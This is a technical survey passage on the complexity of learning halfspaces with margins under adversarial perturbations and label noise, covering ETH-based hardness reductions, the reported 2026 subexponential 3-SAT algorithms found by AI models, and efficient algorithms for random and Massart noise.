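The reduction starts from a problem called Label Cover. An instance has k left vertices, each of which must receive one label from a long list, and a set of right vertices. Each right vertex has Δ neighbours on the left and a rule for translating each neighbour's label into a shorter one. A labeling covers a right vertex if all Δ translations agree. In an instance built from a 3-SAT formula, for example, a left vertex could stand for a group of clauses and its labels for assignments to the variables in them. The right vertices would then check that different groups assign the same values to the variables they share.

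Trying all labelings takes time n^O(k), where n is the total number of vertex-label pairs. Pasin Manurangsi proved that, under Gap-ETH, no algorithm running in time f(k)·n^o(k) can distinguish instances where some labeling covers every right vertex from instances where, under every labeling, almost no right vertex has even two neighbours whose translations agree.

The halfspace has a weight for each pair (u, σ) of a left vertex and a label. In the intended weight vector, this weight is 1/k if the labeling assigns σ to u, and 0 otherwise. The k nonzero weights sum to 1, so the vector has ℓ1 norm 1, as required (ℓ1 is the dual norm of ℓ∞).

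Earlier reductions tested such a vector with local examples, which involve only a constant number of the nonzero weights. One example might check that a single weight is not too large, and another that two neighbours agree at one right vertex. All input coordinates lie between −1 and 1 and each nonzero weight is 1/k, so an example that involves three of these weights gets a score of at most 3/k from them. Requiring a much larger margin does not help because, as Diakonikolas and colleagues point out, the all-zero vector would then satisfy the constraints almost as well as the intended one. The problem does not arise in ℓ2, where k equal weights with ℓ2 norm 1 are each 1/√k.

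If the margin γ were about 1/k, ruling out time n^o(k) would rule out only time d^o(1/γ) for the learner. The full bound requires a margin of about 1/√k, which in turn requires examples whose scores depend on many nonzero weights at once.

Diakonikolas and colleagues build these examples from random signs, each +1 or −1. They divide the right vertices into groups so that every left vertex has exactly one neighbour in each group. To generate an example, they pick a group and draw an independent random sign for each combination of a right vertex in the group and a short label. The coordinate for (u, σ) is the sign drawn for u's neighbour in that group and the translation of σ. The example itself has label +1.

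Suppose the labeling covers every right vertex. The Δ neighbours of a right vertex then share a sign, so their weights add up to a block of Δ/k. There are k/Δ such blocks with independent signs, and the variance of the score is

(k/Δ)·(Δ/k)² = Δ/k.

If no two translations agree, all k weights receive independent signs, and the variance is k·(1/k)² = 1/k. The typical score is √(Δ/k) in the first case and √(1/k) in the second. Both are of order 1/√k, but they differ by a constant factor of √Δ.

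With four left vertices and Δ = 2, a labeling that covers both right vertices in the group gives two blocks of weight ½. The score is 1 when both signs are positive, which happens with probability 1/4. If the translations disagree, there are four separate weights of ¼, and all four signs must be positive for the score to reach 1, which happens with probability 1/16.

For large k, let Δ = 64 and γ = 2/√k. With full agreement, the standard deviation of the score is 8/√k, so the margin is a quarter of a standard deviation. By the normal approximation, about 40 percent of the examples reach it. With no agreement, the standard deviation is 1/√k, so the margin is two standard deviations and only about 2.3 percent reach it. The failure rates are therefore about 60 and 98 percent, a ratio of 1.63. The ratio cannot reach 2 in this construction because positive and negative scores are equally likely,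 which means even the best halfspace fails on at least half of the sign examples. Diakonikolas and colleagues state their theorem for a ratio of 1.5 and note that any constant below 2 would work.

The full reduction adds other examples to handle weight vectors of different shapes, and the lowest error in the resulting problem can be as small as n^(−O(√k)). A learner must run with ε below that error, so the factor poly(1/ε) may be as large as n^O(√k). That factor is still n^o(k), and the total running time contradicts Manurangsi's theorem.

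Diakonikolas and colleagues called ℓ∞ perturbations provably harder based on this result and the algorithm for finite p, whose running time has a degree in d that does not depend on γ. They left open whether a learner with a large slack, such as ν = 0.9, could be faster.

### The algorithm that refuted ETH

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm, found by one of its models, that solves 3-SAT in subexponential time. It works for every fixed clause width and also counts the satisfying assignments. According to Computational Complexity, its running time on a formula with n variables and m clauses is

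(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n·log log n/√(log n)).

A Lean proof confirms a slightly weaker bound that is still subexponential. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation, also formalized in Lean. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm on 16 October without human input, using 14 million output tokens. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the same running time for both algorithms.

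Simpler proofs followed. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted theirs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports an 18-page self-contained proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass from November.

The factor log log n/√(log n) tends to zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every constant c > 0, and ETH is therefore false. Gap-ETH is also false, because an algorithm that decides satisfiability exactly also distinguishes satisfiable formulas from those far from satisfiable.

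The factor falls very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and a hidden constant of 1, it equals 1 at n = 2^16, ½ at n = 2^256, and about 0.11 at n = 2^16384. The algorithm stops being an exhaustive search only on even larger inputs, as Szeider calculated from its parameters in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. The version in the main text searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. The version in an appendix, which achieves the stated running time, does so whenever there are fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The second threshold has 39,457 digits, and no computer could store a formula of that size. ETH concerns the limit of large n, so an algorithm with such a large threshold can still refute it.

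### Why no faster learner follows

The reductions turn a fast learner into a fast algorithm for satisfiability, but not the reverse. The new satisfiability algorithm therefore removes the evidence against faster learners without providing a faster learner.

To use the algorithm for learning, we would have to write the learning problem as a formula with few variables. Such attempts often fail because the formula needs too many. Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because the reduction to 3-SAT introduces too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes a similar obstacle for graph problems whose solutions must be connected. The natural encoding of connectivity uses on the order of n·log n variables, and the extra log n factor outweighs the saving of about √(log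 n)/log log n.

For halfspaces, the direct encoding is much worse. After a random projection, a halfspace has about 1/γ² weights, ignoring logarithmic factors. The formula must also compute the score of each of about 1/(ε²γ²) training examples, and each score is a sum of 1/γ² terms. Recording the intermediate results requires about 1/(ε²γ⁴) variables. For γ = ε = 0.1, that is a million variables, while the exponent in the existing ℓ2 learners is of order 1/γ² = 100. A more efficient encoding might exist, but the new algorithm alone does not provide one.

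### The clique bound stands

ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], so its refutation removes one argument for FPT ≠ W[1] but does not contradict it. Molter explains the relationship through M[1], a class contained in W[1]. FPT ≠ M[1] is equivalent to a version of ETH that rules out only subexponential algorithms with computable guarantees. The new algorithms have explicit running times, so they refute this version too, and FPT = M[1]. W[1] may still contain problems outside M[1], and the refutation does not show that the clique problem is in FPT.

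Encoding clique as satisfiability does not help either. About k·log n variables are enough to name k vertices, but a clause that excludes an unlinked pair must contain the variables for both vertices, so its width grows with log n. The new algorithm handles only clauses of fixed width. Splitting long clauses into short ones adds variables for each excluded pair, so the number of variables grows polynomially with n instead of logarithmically.

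The lower bound for α = 1 therefore still has its original basis. ETH had also supported a sharper version, because it implies that no algorithm can find a clique of size k in time f(k)·n^o(k). Since 1/γ² is proportional to k in the clique reduction, if ETH were true, no proper learner with α = 1 could run in time f(1/γ)·(d/ε)^o(1/γ²). The subset search would then be optimal up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

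This sharper version now needs another assumption. Stefan Szeider has proposed one, the k×k Clique Hypothesis. The problem is to find a clique with one vertex from each row of a graph whose vertices form a k×k grid. Trying all k^k choices takes time 2^O(k·log k), and the hypothesis is that no algorithm takes time 2^o(k·log k). Molter reports Szeider's proof that this would rule out f(k)·n^o(k)-time algorithms for ordinary clique. The new algorithms are not known to refute the hypothesis, although Szeider showed that one of their methods helps when very few pairs of rows contain an unlinked pair of vertices. If the hypothesis also holds for randomized algorithms, the clique reduction then gives the sharper bound for learners. This last step is an inference from the reduction, not a published theorem.

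### The ℓ2 bound has a weaker replacement

In 1990, Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed a weaker hypothesis, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which states that no algorithm decides whether a formula of length L is satisfiable in time 2^(L^(1−c)), for any constant c > 0. Brunner and colleagues proved that SH is equivalent to the same statement about 3-SAT, with the number of variables n in place of L. SH rules out running times such as 2^(n^0.99) but permits 2^(n/log n).

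The new algorithms do not contradict SH. Their exponent is of order n·log log n/√(log n), which exceeds n^(1−c) for every constant c > 0 once n is large enough. The exponent is therefore n^(1−o(1)).

The ℓ2 bound appears to need only SH. This is an inference from the 2019 reduction and the 2026 paper, which does not discuss halfspaces. The inference assumes that the full 2019 proof uses ETH as its outline describes, through a gap problem only slightly larger than the original formula.

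Brunner and colleagues proved a general rule for transferring such bounds. Suppose a reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with s variables and clauses into a problem whose parameter is at most s^(b+o(1)). Under SH, no algorithm solves the problem in time 2^O(parameter^(1/b−c)), up to polynomial factors. For halfspaces the parameter is 1/γ. The gap problem has size s^(1+o(1)) and the margin is about one over the square root of this size, so b = ½ and 1/b = 2. The rule excludes time

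2^((1/γ)^(2−c))·poly(d, 1/ε)

for every constant c > 0. The 2019 theorem excluded exactly these running times, so replacing ETH with SH costs nothing in the stated bound. The 2−o(1) in its exponent had already given up the small factors that SH cannot detect.

Reducing the number of clauses needs more care than it did under ETH. A formula with n variables can have about n³ clauses, which would make the gap problem too large. Sparsification replaces the formula with a list of formulas that have fewer clauses, and the original is satisfiable exactly when at least one formula in the list is. The usual argument allows 2^(ηn) formulas for a small constant η, which is too many under SH. Manurangsi, followed by Brunner and colleagues, let η shrink with n. For a small constant δ, this produces 2^O(n^(1−δ)) formulas with O(n^(1+Cδ)) clauses each, where C is another constant.

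A learner with running time 2^((1/γ)^1.99) would solve a gap problem of size N in time about 2^(N^0.995). If Cδ = 0.004, each formula has about n^1.004 clauses, so solving it takes time about 2^(n^(1.004 × 0.995)), or roughly 2^(n^0.999). The logarithmic factors from Dinur's theorem do not change the n^0.999 term by a fixed power of n. The number of formulas and the time for each both stay below the limit in SH, so the contradiction remains.

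Two further results support the inference. Brunner and colleagues show that under SH no algorithm solves the gap version of 3-SAT with m clauses in time 2^(m^(1−c)), which Manurangsi had derived from the equivalent hypothesis about 3-SAT. They also extend their rule to randomized algorithms, provided that SH holds for such algorithms too.

Under the same assumption, proper learning remains harder than improper learning. This separation could hold even if SH failed. Suppose the fastest algorithm for satisfiability took about 2^(L^β) time for some β below 1. The reduction would then rule out learners with running time 2^((1/γ)^a) for every a below 2β. If β is above ½, some of these running times are still longer than the kernel method's 2^Õ(1/γ).

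### The ℓ∞ bound does not

SH is too weak to imply the ℓ∞ bound as stated. The bound rules out every exponent that grows more slowly than 1/γ², including 1/(γ²·log(1/γ)). But a learner with that exponent would improve on exhaustive search for the gap problem by only a logarithmic factor in the exponent, which SH allows.

A weaker bound might be within reach. Suppose one could prove Label Cover hard for instances in which k is a small power of the formula's size, k = s^β, and each left vertex has about 2^(s^(1−β)) labels. Then d would be roughly 2^(s^(1−β)) and γ about s^(−β/2). A learner with running time 2^((1/γ)^C)·d^((1/γ)^(2−c)) would take

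2^(s^(βC/2)) · 2^(s^(1−βc/2))

steps, up to lower-order factors in the exponents. For any fixed C, choosing β below 2/C makes both powers of s smaller than 1, and the learner would violate SH. This would still show that ℓ∞ is harder than ℓ2, since the ℓ2 learner has a fixed degree in d and a separate factor of 2^O(1/γ²).

The calculation is only a sketch of what might be possible. It needs a new version of Manurangsi's Label Cover theorem, because the existing proof assumes Gap-ETH. There is some precedent for replacing such an assumption. Manurangsi had used ETH to rule out good approximations for finding a dense set of k vertices in a graph, and in October 2026 he revised the proof to use the hypothesis equivalent to SH instead, with a somewhat weaker conclusion.

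The parameterized assumptions do not yield the lower bound either. The k×k Clique Hypothesis rules out finding an exact clique in time f(k)·n^o(k), but the ℓ∞ reduction starts from the problem of distinguishing instances with a perfect labeling from those where every labeling is very poor. FPT ≠ W[1] has the same limitation, and it rules out only running times of the form g(k)·poly(n). Since ε can be as small as n^(−O(√k)), even a learner with running time f(1/γ)·poly(d, 1/ε) could take n^O(√k) steps on the reduction's output, which would not contradict FPT ≠ W[1]. A gap version of the assumption would therefore not be enough without a new reduction.

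One could instead assume directly that Label Cover with a gap has no f(k)·n^o(k)-time algorithm, and the reduction to halfspaces would work unchanged. The new 3-SAT algorithms are not known to contradict this assumption for general instances, because direct encodings of Label Cover run into the same problem with long clauses as encodings of clique. But Gap-ETH was the main reason to believe the assumption, and the instances that came from 3-SAT are now known to be easier than the theorem implied. The assumption is also much more specialized than SH or FPT ≠ W[1].

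It is therefore open again whether proper learning is harder under ℓ∞ perturbations than under ℓ2 perturbations for constant approximation ratios above 1. The known ℓ∞ learner is still slower, since the exponent of d in its running time is of order 1/γ², but no standard assumption that survives the refutation is known to rule out an ℓ∞ learner as fast as the ℓ2 one.

The table shows the status of each bound as of December 2026. All the bounds concern proper learners and need versions of the assumptions that cover randomized algorithms.

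| Result | Original assumption | Present status |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1: no time f(1/γ)·poly(d, 1/ε) | FPT ≠ W[1] | Unaffected |
| α = 1: no time f(1/γ)·(d/ε)^o(1/γ²) | ETH | Assumption refuted; follows from the k×k Clique Hypothesis (inference) |
| Any constant α, ℓ2: no time 2^((1/γ)^(2−c))·poly(d, 1/ε) for any constant c > 0 | ETH | Assumption refuted; appears to follow from SH (inference) |
| α = 1.5, ℓ∞, small ν: no time f(1/γ)·d^o(1/γ²)·poly(1/ε) | Gap-ETH | Assumption refuted; no standard replacement known |
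| ℓ∞ harder than fixed finite p for constant α > 1 | Gap-ETH | Open; a weaker Label Cover theorem under SH might restore it |

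## Efficient learning under random and bounded label noise

The hardness results so far allow labels to be wrong in any way. If the noise instead flips each label independently with probability at most η, there are algorithms that work for every input distribution and run in polynomial time, including in 1/γ. Montasser and colleagues proved this in 2020 for robust error under random classification noise. Under Massart noise, the published polynomial-time guarantees cover only ordinary error.

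### Noise that averages out

For any function f of the input x, random noise that flips each label y with probability η multiplies the average of y·f(x) by 1 − 2η. At η = 0.1, a clean average of 0.4 becomes 0.32, and a learner who knows η can divide by 0.8 to recover the clean average.

Many learning algorithms need only such averages. A statistical query (SQ) algorithm asks for the average of a bounded function of x and y and receives an answer accurate to within a tolerance τ. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) recounts Michael Kearns's proof that every class efficiently learnable from statistical queries is also learnable under random noise at any rate below ½.

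The Perceptron has a statistical query (SQ) version, so halfspaces with a margin are efficiently learnable under random label noise. Tom Bylander had reached the same conclusion in 1994 by adapting the Perceptron directly. These results concern ordinary error, and Montasser and colleagues noted that nobody had explicitly connected them to adversarial robustness.

### Why hinge loss fails

The number of robust errors is not a convex function of w, so learners minimize a surrogate loss instead. A common choice is the hinge loss, which charges an example with signed score s = y(w·x) the amount

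max(0, 1 − s/γ).

This works well with clean labels. The robust halfspace w* has margin at least γ on every example and so has zero loss, and any w with low loss has small margins on only a few examples.

This no longer works under random noise. Let z be the signed score that w gives a point under its correct label. When the noise flips the label, the score becomes −z and the loss is 1 + z/γ, which grows with z. Minimizing the loss therefore favors a w that puts correctly classified points closer to the hyperplane.

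Take η = 0.1, γ = 0.2 and ℓ2 perturbations, and suppose the correct label is always +1. The inputs are (1, 0) with probability 0.8, and (0.3, 0.5) and (0.3, −0.3) with probability 0.1 each. The halfspace (1, 0) has margin at least 0.3 on all of them, but its average hinge loss is 0.53. The minimizer of this loss is (0.2, 0.28), with a loss of 0.29. It gives the first two inputs a score of exactly 0.2 and the third a score of −0.024, so it misclassifies the third even without an adversary.

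### The tilted loss

Montasser and colleagues repair the hinge loss by changing its two slopes:

φ(s) = (1−λ)(1 − s/γ) for s ≤ γ,
φ(s) = λ(1 − s/γ) for s > γ,

where λ = (εγ/2 + η)/(1 + εγ).

Setting λ = 0 gives the hinge loss. With a positive λ, the loss keeps falling slightly as the margin grows past the kink at γ. The loss is still convex because λ < ½ makes the slope steeper to the left of the kink.

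For η = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, λ is 0.11/1.02, or about 0.108. The table compares the two losses. The last two columns average over the noise, which replaces z with −z in 10 percent of cases.

| Score | Hinge loss | Tilted loss | Average hinge loss | Average tilted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.5 | 3.12 | 3.15 | 2.79 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.178 |
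| 0.5 | 0 | −0.16 | 0.35 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.43 | 0.6 | 0.147 |

The average hinge loss is lowest at a score of 0.2 and then rises, while the average tilted loss falls throughout. Beyond γ, the slope of the average tilted loss is (η − λ)/γ, so λ must exceed η for the decrease in loss on correct labels to outweigh the increase on flipped ones.

But λ must be only slightly larger than η. If the reward for large scores were big, a learner could lower the loss by raising the scores of some points while misclassifying others. Here λ − η is 0.008, and the minimizer for the three inputs above is about (1, 0.02), which gives them scores of 1, 0.31 and 0.29.

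The table also gives a short proof that the learner succeeds for these parameters. Suppose all inputs lie in the unit ball of the adversary's norm and w has dual norm at most 1, so no score exceeds 1. The halfspace w* scores at least 0.2 on every point, so its average loss is at most 0.178. Suppose the learner finds a w within 0.008 of the minimum, so that its average loss is at most 0.186. Every point costs at least 0.147, and a point with a score of 0.1 or less costs at least 0.535. If p is the fraction of such low-scoring points, then

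0.147 + p(0.535 − 0.147) ≤ 0.186,

so p is at most about 0.10. At radius 0.1, w fails on these points and on the flipped labels among the rest. Its robust error is therefore at most 0.1 + 0.9p, or about 0.19, which is below η + ε = 0.2.

### The guarantee and the slack

The theorem assumes that some halfspace classifies every input correctly with margin greater than γ, and that random noise then corrupts the labels at rate η. With high probability, the learner returns a halfspace with robust error at most η + ε at radius γ/2. The running time is polynomial in d, 1/ε, 1/γ and 1/(1−2η), for any ℓp perturbations and any input distribution.

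The learner is thus only half as robust as the benchmark. Montasser and colleagues remark that the proof extends to radius (1−c)γ for any constant c > 0. They also state the result once for the full radius γ, but their proof of that version relies on the theorem with the reduced radius.

The algorithm minimizes the loss by stochastic mirror descent over vectors of dual norm at most 1. Each step draws one example and moves w in a direction that lowers the loss on that example, using a distance suited to the norm. For ℓ2 perturbations, this is ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a projection back into the unit ball. For ℓ∞ perturbations, it updates shares of weight by multiplication, like the online learner described earlier, and needs a factor of log d more examples.

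For ℓ2 and fixed η, the paper states that about 1/(ε²γ²) examples are enough, but this count leaves out the slope of the tilted loss, which is about 1/γ. The number of steps grows with the square of the ratio of the slope to the required accuracy. Since the accuracy is of order εγ, the argument gives 1/(ε²γ⁴).

A second loss in the paper's appendix does achieve 1/(ε²γ²). It comes from a function u(s) that estimates the probability of a positive label at score s. The function equals η below −γ, rises linearly to 1−η at γ, and stays constant after that. With labels coded as 0 and 1, the slope of the loss is u(s) − y, which never exceeds 1 in absolute value.

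Consider a positive point with a score above γ. With probability 1−η its label is 1 and the loss has slope −η, and with probability η its label is 0 and the slope is 1−η. These slopes average to zero, so the average loss is flat above γ. Integrating the average slope from (1−c)γ to γ shows that a point with a score of (1−c)γ or less has an average loss at least (1−2η)c²γ/4 above the minimum. If the learner's average loss is within ε(1−2η)c²γ/4 of the minimum, at most a fraction ε of the points have such low scores.

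By the same calculation, the number of examples this guarantee requires grows like 1/c⁴ as the slack c shrinks, so being robust at 0.9γ instead of 0.5γ takes 625 times as many. For the tilted loss, the number grows only like 1/c².

### Why Massart noise defeats a single convex loss

Under Massart noise, the probability of a flip, η(x), depends on the point, so averages no longer shrink by a known factor. This also affects the tilted loss, whose average slope beyond γ becomes (η(x) − λ)/γ. The learner needs λ above η to handle the noisiest points, but then the average loss falls steeply as scores rise beyond γ at points whose labels are rarely flipped.

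The problem is easiest to see in the leaky ReLU loss, which has the same two slopes with the kink moved to zero. Up to scaling, it charges an example

(1−η)·|w·x| if w misclassifies it, and −η·|w·x| if w is right.

The factor |w·x| gives points far from the hyperplane more influence. Let η = γ = 0.1, and let every correct label be +1. Suppose 80 percent of the inputs are at (0.1, 0.99) and are labeled correctly. The other 20 percent are at (0.1, −0.2), and the noise flips 10 percent of their labels. The halfspace (1, 0) has margin 0.1 on both groups and errs only on the flipped labels, which are 2 percent of the data. Its average loss is −0.008.

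The minimizer over the unit ball is about (0.45, 0.89), with a loss of −0.053. It scores 0.93 on the large group and −0.13 on the small one, and its error is 18 percent. The high score on the large group lowers the loss more than misclassifying the small group raises it, because the small group is near the hyperplane. If the noise also flipped 10 percent of the labels in the large group, as random noise would, the average loss from correct predictions there would be zero, and the minimizer would classify both groups correctly.

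Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019) showed in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* that natural approaches based on convex surrogates, and refinements of them, fail in this way even with a margin.

### Learning region by region

They also gave the first efficient algorithm, answering a question Robert Sloan posed in the 1980s. Diakonikolas and Kane (2020) point out in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* that before this algorithm, nobody knew how to guarantee even 49 percent error efficiently when η was 1 percent.

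The algorithm minimizes the leaky ReLU loss but uses the minimizer to classify only some of the points. The loss weights each point by |w·x|, so the average loss is a sum over all distances t of the excess of errors over the rate η among points with |w·x| ≥ t. The halfspace w* has a loss of at most zero, so the minimizer does too. Therefore, for some t, the minimizer errs on at most a fraction η of the points with |w·x| ≥ t, apart from sampling error.

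The learner uses w only for those points, sets them aside, and repeats the procedure on the rest. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 selects the large group, which w classifies correctly. The next round runs on only the small group and easily fits it. The final classifier is a list of halfspaces, each with its own region, and its error is at most η + ε.

This learner is improper, but Sitan Chen, Frederic Koehler, Ankur Moitra and Morris Yau found a proper one in 2020. When the current w has too much error, their method finds a band of points on which the loss is too high and uses the gradient of the loss on that band as a cutting plane.

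### Reweighting the loss

A band may contain only a fraction ε of the data, so estimating the loss within it takes many examples. Diakonikolas and Zarifis and, independently, Chandrasekaran and colleagues avoid this by using every example, each with its own weight. Dividing the leaky ReLU loss by |w·x| would cancel the unwanted factor and leave exactly the error minus η, but the result is not convex because w appears in the denominator. Both algorithms therefore compute the denominator from the current w and hold it fixed for one step before updating it, so each step uses a different convex loss.

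The Perspectron of Chandrasekaran and colleagues draws one example at a time and replaces w with

w − μ·(β·sign(w·x) − y)·x / (|w·x| + γ),

where μ is a step size and β = 1 − 2η. The added γ keeps the step from becoming huge when x lies near the hyperplane. At η = 0.1, the term in parentheses has size 1.8 when w is wrong and 0.2 when it is right, with opposite effects on a given point. If w classifies a point correctly and the noise flips its label 10 percent of the time, the pushes cancel on average.

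In the two-group example, the weights at the leaky ReLU minimizer are 0.93 for the large group and 0.13 for the small one. Dividing by |w·x| + γ changes them to 0.90 and 0.57, which gives the small group enough influence to move w towards the right answer.

The proof follows the squared distance from w to w*. Let v be the vector that the update multiplies by μ and subtracts from w. For every input x, the average of v·(w − w*) over the label is at least

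2·(err(x) − η),

where err(x) is the probability that w is wrong at x. If the total error is η + ε or more, the average over all inputs is at least 2ε, so a small enough step reduces the expected squared distance. This can't continue for long because the distance starts at 1. After about 16/(ε²γ²) steps, at least one w along the way has error below η + ε/2 with probability at least ½. The algorithm repeats the run a few times and uses fresh examples to select the best w. For ε = γ = 0.1, one run takes 160,000 examples.

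The algorithm of Diakonikolas and Zarifis differs mainly in dividing by the larger of |w·x| and γ/2. Both papers prove that about 1/(γ²ε²) examples are enough to reach ordinary error η + ε.

### The cost of efficiency in examples

If η is well below ½, a learner with unlimited time needs only about 1/(γ²ε) examples, as with clean labels. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence that no efficient algorithm can learn from so few examples, even under random noise.

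In the hard instances, inputs are uniform over vectors with coordinates ±1, the noise rate is 1/3, and the true halfspace labels only a fraction of order ε of the inputs positive. A learner with unlimited time can test every candidate halfspace on the few inputs that the candidate labels positive. About 1/ε examples contain a constant number of these inputs, so the number of examples needed grows only as 1/ε.

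By the theorem, an SQ algorithm must either make more than polynomially many queries in 1/γ or need a precision that would take about 1/(γ^(1/2)ε²) examples to simulate. An efficient SQ algorithm has to find the direction of the halfspace without trying every candidate. Halfspaces with nearly perpendicular weight vectors are almost uncorrelated, so a single query gives information about only a few of them, and the signal it must detect is smaller than ε. Averaging n examples leaves an error of order 1/√n, which explains the factor 1/ε² in the bound.

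Diakonikolas and Zarifis report that a related bound from *Near-Optimal Bounds for Learning Gaussian Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (2023) can be adapted to give an SQ bound of 1/(γε²). For γ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound is 10⁸ examples, while a learner with unlimited time would need 10⁷ and the best efficient algorithms use 10¹⁰. The dependence on ε is therefore settled for SQ algorithms, but a factor of 1/γ remains open when ε is small.

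The 2023 paper also gives an algorithm for random noise that needs about 1/(γ²ε²) examples, and lists 1/(γ⁴ε²) as the best earlier count. For fixed η, however, learning with the second loss of Montasser and colleagues already took only 1/(γ²ε²) examples and also guaranteed robustness. The newer algorithm is better when there is little noise, needing only about 1/(γ²ε) examples if η is of order ε.

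The table lists the efficient algorithms for ℓ2 margins, all of which achieve error η + ε. It omits constants, logarithms and the dependence on η.

| Learner | Noise | Examples | Output | Error bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montasser and colleagues, tilted loss | Random | 1/(γ⁴ε²) | Halfspace | Robust, at γ/2 |
| Montasser and colleagues, second loss | Random | 1/(γ²ε²) | Halfspace | Robust, at γ/2 |
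| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2023 | Random | 1/(γ²ε²) | Halfspace | Ordinary |
| Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos | Massart | 1/(γ³ε⁵) | List of halfspaces | Ordinary |
| Chen and colleagues | Massart | 1/(γ⁴ε³) | Halfspace | Ordinary |
| Diakonikolas and Zarifis | Massart | 1/(γ²ε²) | Halfspace | Ordinary |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Massart | 1/(γ²ε²) | Halfspace | Ordinary |

### Why the target is η and not OPT

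Under Massart noise, an error target of η may be far too loose. If the noise flips 40 percent of the labels on 1 percent of the inputs and none elsewhere, OPT is 0.4 percent, but a guarantee of η + ε allows an error of more than 40 percent.

Strong evidence suggests that efficient algorithms cannot do much better in the worst case. Diakonikolas and Kane proved that no efficient SQ algorithm can guarantee an error below a constant times η, even when OPT is as small as 2^(−(log d)^c) for a constant c < 1. In 2022, Rajai Nasser and Stefan Tiegel sharpened the bound to η. The algorithms in the table all fit the SQ model, so none of them can be improved to reach OPT + ε without a step outside that model.

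Statistical query (SQ) lower bounds do not apply to every algorithm. The standard example is learning parity functions, which output whether the sum of certain input bits is odd. Gaussian elimination learns them quickly from noiseless examples, but SQ algorithms need exponentially many queries. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) calls parities the only notable class known to be efficiently learnable but not efficiently learnable from statistical queries. Even with random noise, an algorithm by Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman learns parities on n bits in time 2^O(n/log n), which is faster than the SQ lower bound allows.

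*Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) removed this limitation by assuming that learning with errors has no subexponential-time algorithm. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time learner of any kind can guarantee an error below a constant times η, again even when OPT is very small.

Both kinds of lower bound concern ordinary error, but they also apply to robust learners, because a classifier's robust error is at least its ordinary error and, with a margin, the true halfspace has the same error with or without the adversary. The bounds are consistent with the agnostic algorithms described earlier, which approach OPT in polynomial time only when γ is fixed.

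Getting close to OPT in polynomial time requires further assumptions or information. For halfspaces with a constant term, *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026) reports that the only known efficient learners that get close to OPT beyond Gaussian inputs use comparison queries, which provide more information than labels. For Gaussian inputs, *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) gives a learner with near-optimal error that also tests whether the data satisfy its assumptions.

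Learning linear classifiers under random label noise is easy only when there are two labels. *Statistical Query Hardness of Multiclass Linear Classification with Random Classification Noise* (Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studies the case of more labels, where the noise turns label i into label j with a known probability. An SQ algorithm needs more than polynomial resources to reach the optimal error even with three labels. With more labels and noise that makes them harder to tell apart, it cannot efficiently get within any constant factor of the optimal error.

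### Robust learning under Massart noise

Montasser and colleagues left robust learning under Massart noise to future work. For fixed γ, the 2020 agnostic algorithm already achieves robust error close to OPT, because agnostic noise includes Massart noise, but its running time is exponential in 1/γ². No published algorithm appears to give a robust guarantee for Massart noise in time polynomial in 1/γ.

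The Massart learners in the table do not provide one. Their halfspaces classify most points correctly, but the boundaries may pass arbitrarily close to those points, and the list of halfspaces has additional boundaries between its regions.

However, a small change to the Perspectron seems to be enough if the radius has some slack. The argument is an inference from the published proof, not a published theorem. Let r = (1−c)γ be the reduced radius, and project w back into the unit ball after every step. If |w·x| > r, the learner uses the Perspectron's update. If |w·x| ≤ r, w fails at radius r whatever the label is, and the learner instead adds μKyx to w, where

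K = 2(1−η)/((1−2η)cγ).

The old proof needs only one new case. For a point with |w·x| ≤ r, the vector v is now −Kyx. Averaged over the label, v·(w − w*) equals

K(1 − 2η(x))(|w*·x| − z),

where z is again the score of w under the correct label. Since |w*·x| is at least γ and z is at most r, the last factor is at least cγ. The factor 1 − 2η(x) is at least 1 − 2η, so the whole expression is at least 2(1−η). This is exactly 2·(err(x) − η) with err(x) = 1, as it should be for a point that counts as a certain robust error.

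The rest of the proof works with robust error in place of ordinary error. Each step has size at most on the order of 1/((1−2η)cγ), so about 1/((1−2η)²c²γ²ε²) examples would give robust error η + ε at radius (1−c)γ. For fixed η and c, this matches the best sample count for ordinary error. Mirror descent should extend the argument to other ℓp norms, since the new inequality does not depend on the norm.

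## Efficient learning when the inputs follow a well-behaved distribution

The hardness proofs for arbitrary label noise depend on carefully placed inputs, such as those in the clique reduction. If the inputs come from a well-behaved distribution, only the labels can be arbitrary, and agnostic learning becomes much easier.

Most of the theory concerns three kinds of distribution. Under the standard Gaussian, the coordinates are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. A log-concave distribution has a density whose logarithm is a concave function. Examples include the Gaussian and the uniform distribution over any convex body. A log-concave distribution is isotropic if it has mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. Under the uniform distribution on the hypercube, each coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

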